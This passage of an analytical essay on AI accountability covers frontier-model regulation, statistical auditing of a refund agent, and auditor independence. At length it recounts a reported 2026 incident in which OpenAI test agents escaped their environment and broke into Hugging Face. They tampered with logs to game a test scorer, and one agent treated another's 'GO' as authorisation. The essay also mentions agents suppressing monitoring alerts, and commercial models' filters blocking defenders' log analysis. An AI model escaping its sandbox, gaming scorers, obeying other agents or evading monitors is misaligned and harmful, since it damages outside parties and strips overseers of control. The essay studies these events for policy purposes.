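Amodei argues that promises aren't enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models. These companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

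David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. For example, established companies may support expensive rules because new competitors can't afford to comply.

The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover, and a large developer can pay for risk assessments more easily than a small one. But the duties would fall on Anthropic and its biggest rivals, and a 90-day wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most. A plan designed purely to protect Anthropic would probably exempt existing models or let companies choose their own evaluators. Settling the argument would require knowing who appoints the evaluators, who writes the tests, and how large a developer has to be before the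 law applies to it. If the leading companies controlled the appointments and the tests, Sacks would have a strong case whatever Amodei's motives are.

The proposals concern the risk that AI systems become dangerous faster than people can control them, not ordinary mistakes like the $900 refund.

### What an outside audit can establish

Suppose the marketplace hires an auditor to examine its refund agent. A fixed limit is the easiest thing to verify. If the payment company's code rejects every refund above $1,000, the auditor can read the code, try to send a $1,001 refund, and be nearly certain that the limit works. The auditor can also revoke the agent's credential during a test and time how long refunds continue.

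The agent's judgement is harder to verify, because passing a test once doesn't mean it will pass again. If the auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

3 ÷ n

If an agent handles 1,000 test refunds without an error, the auditor can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 0.3%. The marketplace pays about 1.05 million refunds a year, and 0.3% of those would be 3,150 wrong payments. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests without an error. Software can run that many overnight if someone has prepared cases with known answers.

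A bigger problem is that the formula works only if the tests resemble real refunds. If none of the 30,000 invented shoppers shares a surname with another customer, the agent may pass every test and still take the carpenter's $900 the next morning. An auditor who thinks to test shared surnames will find the fault in a few attempts, but won't learn how often it happens. It therefore makes sense to do both kinds of test, and also to trace a random sample of real refunds to the sellers of the returned items, because real refunds include odd cases that nobody thought to invent.

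The result also depends on what the auditor is hired to examine. Under the Accord, auditors will monitor "model safety". An auditor could examine the underlying model for months without seeing the search company's matching software or the marketplace's refund limit. An audit of the whole chain would have helped the carpenter, but it requires access to three companies' systems and records.

### Who pays the auditor

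In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the Accord also has each company hire its own. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. TRUSTe's privacy seals had this weakness.

The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own environmental auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new system made auditors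 about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they examined reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. Smoke is easier to measure than an agent's judgement, and few people are yet qualified to audit agents, which makes it harder to assign auditors at random. But if auditors distort their results when a second engineer could check them with an instrument, auditors of AI agents will probably do so at least as much, because hardly anyone can check their work.

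A government could copy the arrangement by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from an approved list. Insurers could also pay the auditors, since they have their own reason to want a strict audit. Either option would cost little compared with the audit itself. The signatories of the Accord could adopt the arrangement voluntarily by letting the task force choose their auditors.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

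A lift inspector can certify a lift for a year because the lift will change little in that time. The marketplace's agent consists of a model, a set of instructions, search software and payment software, each from a different company. If each company changes its part every two weeks, the agent changes 104 times a year, including eight times during a four-week audit.

Many of these changes will be harmless, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. A new model may follow instructions more literally, so an instruction that used to work may fail. Agents with memory can also change without anybody updating them. In the May version of its framework, IMDA added advice on managing changes because small ones can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes how responsibility is harder to assign when a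 system keeps adapting after deployment.

The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count. A developer could, for instance, specify that its agent will learn from new orders and that its error rate must stay below a stated level. The rule is a compromise, because requiring a new audit after every change would stop companies from fixing faults quickly, and ignoring changes would let a certificate for one agent cover what is in effect another.

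This works for changes that somebody foresaw, but it doesn't work well when an agent finds a new sub-agent while running or when a supplier replaces the underlying model without telling anyone. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act lets developers carry out the assessment themselves, so the company that wants to release an update also decides whether it is substantial.

Companies can reduce the problem by limiting how far a change can spread. In another of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD by default keeps agents that come with a supplier's software inside that supplier's system. If an update makes an agent behave badly, the agent can't reach the rest of MSD's data.

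An auditor can also concentrate on the parts that change least, such as spending caps, stop controls and logs outside the agent. These can stay the same while the model changes, so a certificate for them remains meaningful for longer. A certificate for the agent's judgement could name the exact versions tested and expire when any of them changes, unless the new combination passes a set of automated tests. The auditor would have to keep some of those tests secret and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their agents to pass them.

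A certificate like this could have consequences even without a new law. If the payment company refused to process refunds from any agent whose certificate had lapsed, the marketplace would lose the use of its agent within minutes of an untested change. That would give the marketplace a much stronger reason to run the tests than a company has for meeting a deadline in the Accord.

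## The Hugging Face intrusion and California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The case has since involved nearly every part of accountability. Hugging Face had to work out what had happened, someone had to identify the agents' owner, OpenAI had to explain itself, and California is now asking a court to impose consequences.

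### A record without a name

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts its security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by autonomous agents. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know whose agents had attacked it, or even which model they ran on.

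Its investigators first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction of the intrusion in late July. The daily totals, reproduced in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, add up to 17,613 actions. Hugging Face grouped these into roughly 6,280 clusters, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents accessed five customer datasets and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging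 Face breach* (2026), downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI identified the source of the intrusion. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems and traced it to agents under test. On 20 July they connected those agents to the intrusion, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

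Hugging Face's log showed what the agents had done but was not enough to establish whose they were. Attribution took about a week from the end of the intrusion, without a registry or an agent ID. It depended on OpenAI finding the connection in its own records and admitting it.

The agents also tried to falsify some of the evidence. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The groups found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that the agents ran a large project to tamper with logs of their own actions. The agents were trying to get the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test to accept their solutions as legitimate.

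The agents' written reasoning survived, and it shows that one agent accepted permission from another that had no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Other agents refused to join in.

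### Warnings and missing safeguards

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, a team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, so the security team opened an incident, fixed the problems it knew about and let testing resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know about the unauthorised channel or understand how much the agents were communicating.

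The marketplace's clerk had ten seconds per refund and no picture of the lamp. OpenAI's staff had more time and the power to stop the test, but nobody had put the warnings together for them. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued despite such uncertainty.

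OpenAI also had safeguards that it hadn't applied to this test. In a later experiment, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's explanation for leaving safeguards out is reasonable. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and testing only a restrained model may underestimate that.

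That explanation doesn't apply to monitoring, since software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person needn't make the agent less capable. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitors. Still, it suggests that a kind of safeguard OpenAI already used elsewhere could have prevented most of the damage.

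### What OpenAI disclosed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible. The Record pointed out that the statement did not specify what data they had accessed or for how long. OpenAI also said the models had been trying to get the solutions to the cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI later said that succeeding would have gained them nothing, because its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

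On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. These are far more informative than the system cards and policies that most agent developers publish. But OpenAI had limited METR and Redwood to events between 7 and 13 July, so their analysis leaves out the warnings in May and June and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's report covers both, though Forlini notes that it doesn't include the prompt that researchers gave the agents. An investigator would want that prompt for the same reason that the marketplace should keep its managers' instructions about refunds.

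OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the accompanying blog post it says they "should have". In both, it adds that this is clear with hindsight. A lawyer would care about the difference because "should have" is close to admitting carelessness.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had to acknowledge another episode after outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode separately because it was similar to examples of misbehaviour the company had already shared.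 The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to tell anyone about these events. The EU code of practice it signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web observes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't cover the events and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

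On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports on recent examples. The scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to report.

### From subpoena to complaint

A state can demand answers that a company would not otherwise give. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and later reports. Alabama had sent a subpoena in August, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Duball also mentions reports of a federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident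 notices*.

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which agents had escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If this is true, investigators learned in about two months of three times as many incidents as the public knew about.

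The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

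California relies on two legal theories. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it had strong safeguards while it tested, without adequate protection, models it knew were dangerous. The deception claim will depend on what OpenAI promised, since a statement about ChatGPT's safeguards might be accurate without describing how the company runs internal tests.

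The second theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share, such as by blocking a road or polluting a river. The complaint argues that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. This theory looks harder to prove, because the worst known damage fell on one company and most of the alleged danger lies in the future. But California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before. In 2017, an appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint because they had promoted it decades earlier, though that paint was already on the walls of old houses.

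OpenAI calls its models' actions "unintended" in the technical report. That is probably true but only a partial answer, because neither theory generally requires the state to prove that a company wanted the harm. Hacking laws usually do require intent, a gap the Hawley-Murphy bill would narrow. In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the models and test environment OpenAI chose. OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June partly supports this argument.

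The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the practices. The court orders may matter more than the money, because OpenAI could be held in contempt if it abandoned a safeguard that a judge had required.

None of this is likely to pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. Restitution normally returns money that the defendant took from people, but the agents took data. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim, and there is little sign that it wants to. In OpenAI's July statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Public enforcement is useful in a case like this because it can go ahead even if the victim would rather stay on good terms with the company.

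No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that since July it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created the disclosure framework (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

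The first part of the reply has some support. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the intrusion, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, although not all involved hacking. These numbers don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worse, because METR could count only incidents that companies had described in enough detail. METR also warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

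Bonta said in September that his office was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), which weakens the complaint that OpenAI was singled out. OpenAI's case also stands out because of its scale. In July, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it had found no other comparably severe activity by its models. If every laboratory has the same problem, that could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people.

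The second part of the reply is stronger than it may look. Much of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from OpenAI, and California's complaint uses some of the company's publications against it, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies might decide to publish less. The best remedy is probably a legal duty to report such incidents, with lower penalties for companies that come forward promptly. Companies would then have less to gain from silence, and investigators could compare them more fairly.

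The allegation about 80 incidents also can't be judged without knowing what counts as an incident. A public report may combine several related events, while an answer to a subpoena lists them separately. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and others may have affected outsiders who never found out. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the full list with dates and consequences, but the complaint alleges that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

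### What counts as one violation

The penalty depends on the same problem of counting. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the most the law allows. The court would decide what counts as one violation, and the possible answers differ enormously:

| If one violation is | Number | Penalty per defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole intrusion | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
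| Each alleged loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each cluster of actions | 6,280 | $15.7 million | $31.4 million |
| Each recorded action | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

These figures are illustrations rather than predictions, and even the count of actions depends on when the intrusion is considered to have started. The agents carried out 4,914 of the 17,613 actions on 9 and 10 July, before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. Excluding those actions reduces the last penalty to about $32 million per defendant.

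A court might not count the agents' actions at all. The law penalises business practices, so for the deception claim a court would more naturally count misleading statements or the people who received them. Very large counts have a precedent in a 2022 case, in which a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found that a million Californians had each received one misleading promise from OpenAI, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant, though judges can set a much lower amount per violation.

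The lower figures would hardly affect OpenAI's choices, since paying $200,000 would be cheaper than delaying a model by a day. The higher figures might change how it runs its tests, but a penalty for every action would depend partly on how many actions the agents took. An agent that reads 1,000 harmless files would cost its owner more than one that deletes a hospital's records with a single command. It would be better to base the penalty on the number of people affected and the seriousness of the harm.

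### If somebody else had run the agents

Attribution would probably have failed, or taken much longer, if an anonymous person had run the same agents on rented computers. Hugging Face would have had the same log, but no company would have been searching its own records for a match. The agents also used other people's accounts on outside services, so the trail could have led investigators to another victim first. Police might still have identified the person through payment records or a mistake, as they do with human hackers, but California would have had no one to sue until then.

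Preventing another intrusion would have been harder if the model had been open-weight. OpenAI deactivated the internal model that had driven most of the intrusion, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded copies, and has no logs of how people use them. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Yet Hugging Face could analyse the attack quickly only because it had an open-weight model that would process the evidence, so banning such models would also deprive defenders of a tool.

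Thousands of small harms would pose a different problem, because each would be too minor for anyone to investigate. Agents left 17,000 posts on the German wiki, nearly as many as the actions in the Hugging Face log. The wiki had hardly any users left to complain, and the public heard about the posts only because a few researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history.

The fixed penalty may be the most useful feature of the California suit for the carpenter. Suppose the marketplace's agent wrongly takes $900 from each of 1,000 sellers in California, and the marketplace knowingly leaves the fault in place. Few of the sellers would sue, but an attorney general could bring one case for all of them. If a court treated each payment as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million, compared with the $900,000 the sellers lost. Even a 4% chance of that penalty would justify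 spending $100,000 to check order numbers. But the attorney general would first have to learn that 1,000 separate complaints about missing money had the same cause, and only the marketplace would have them all on file.
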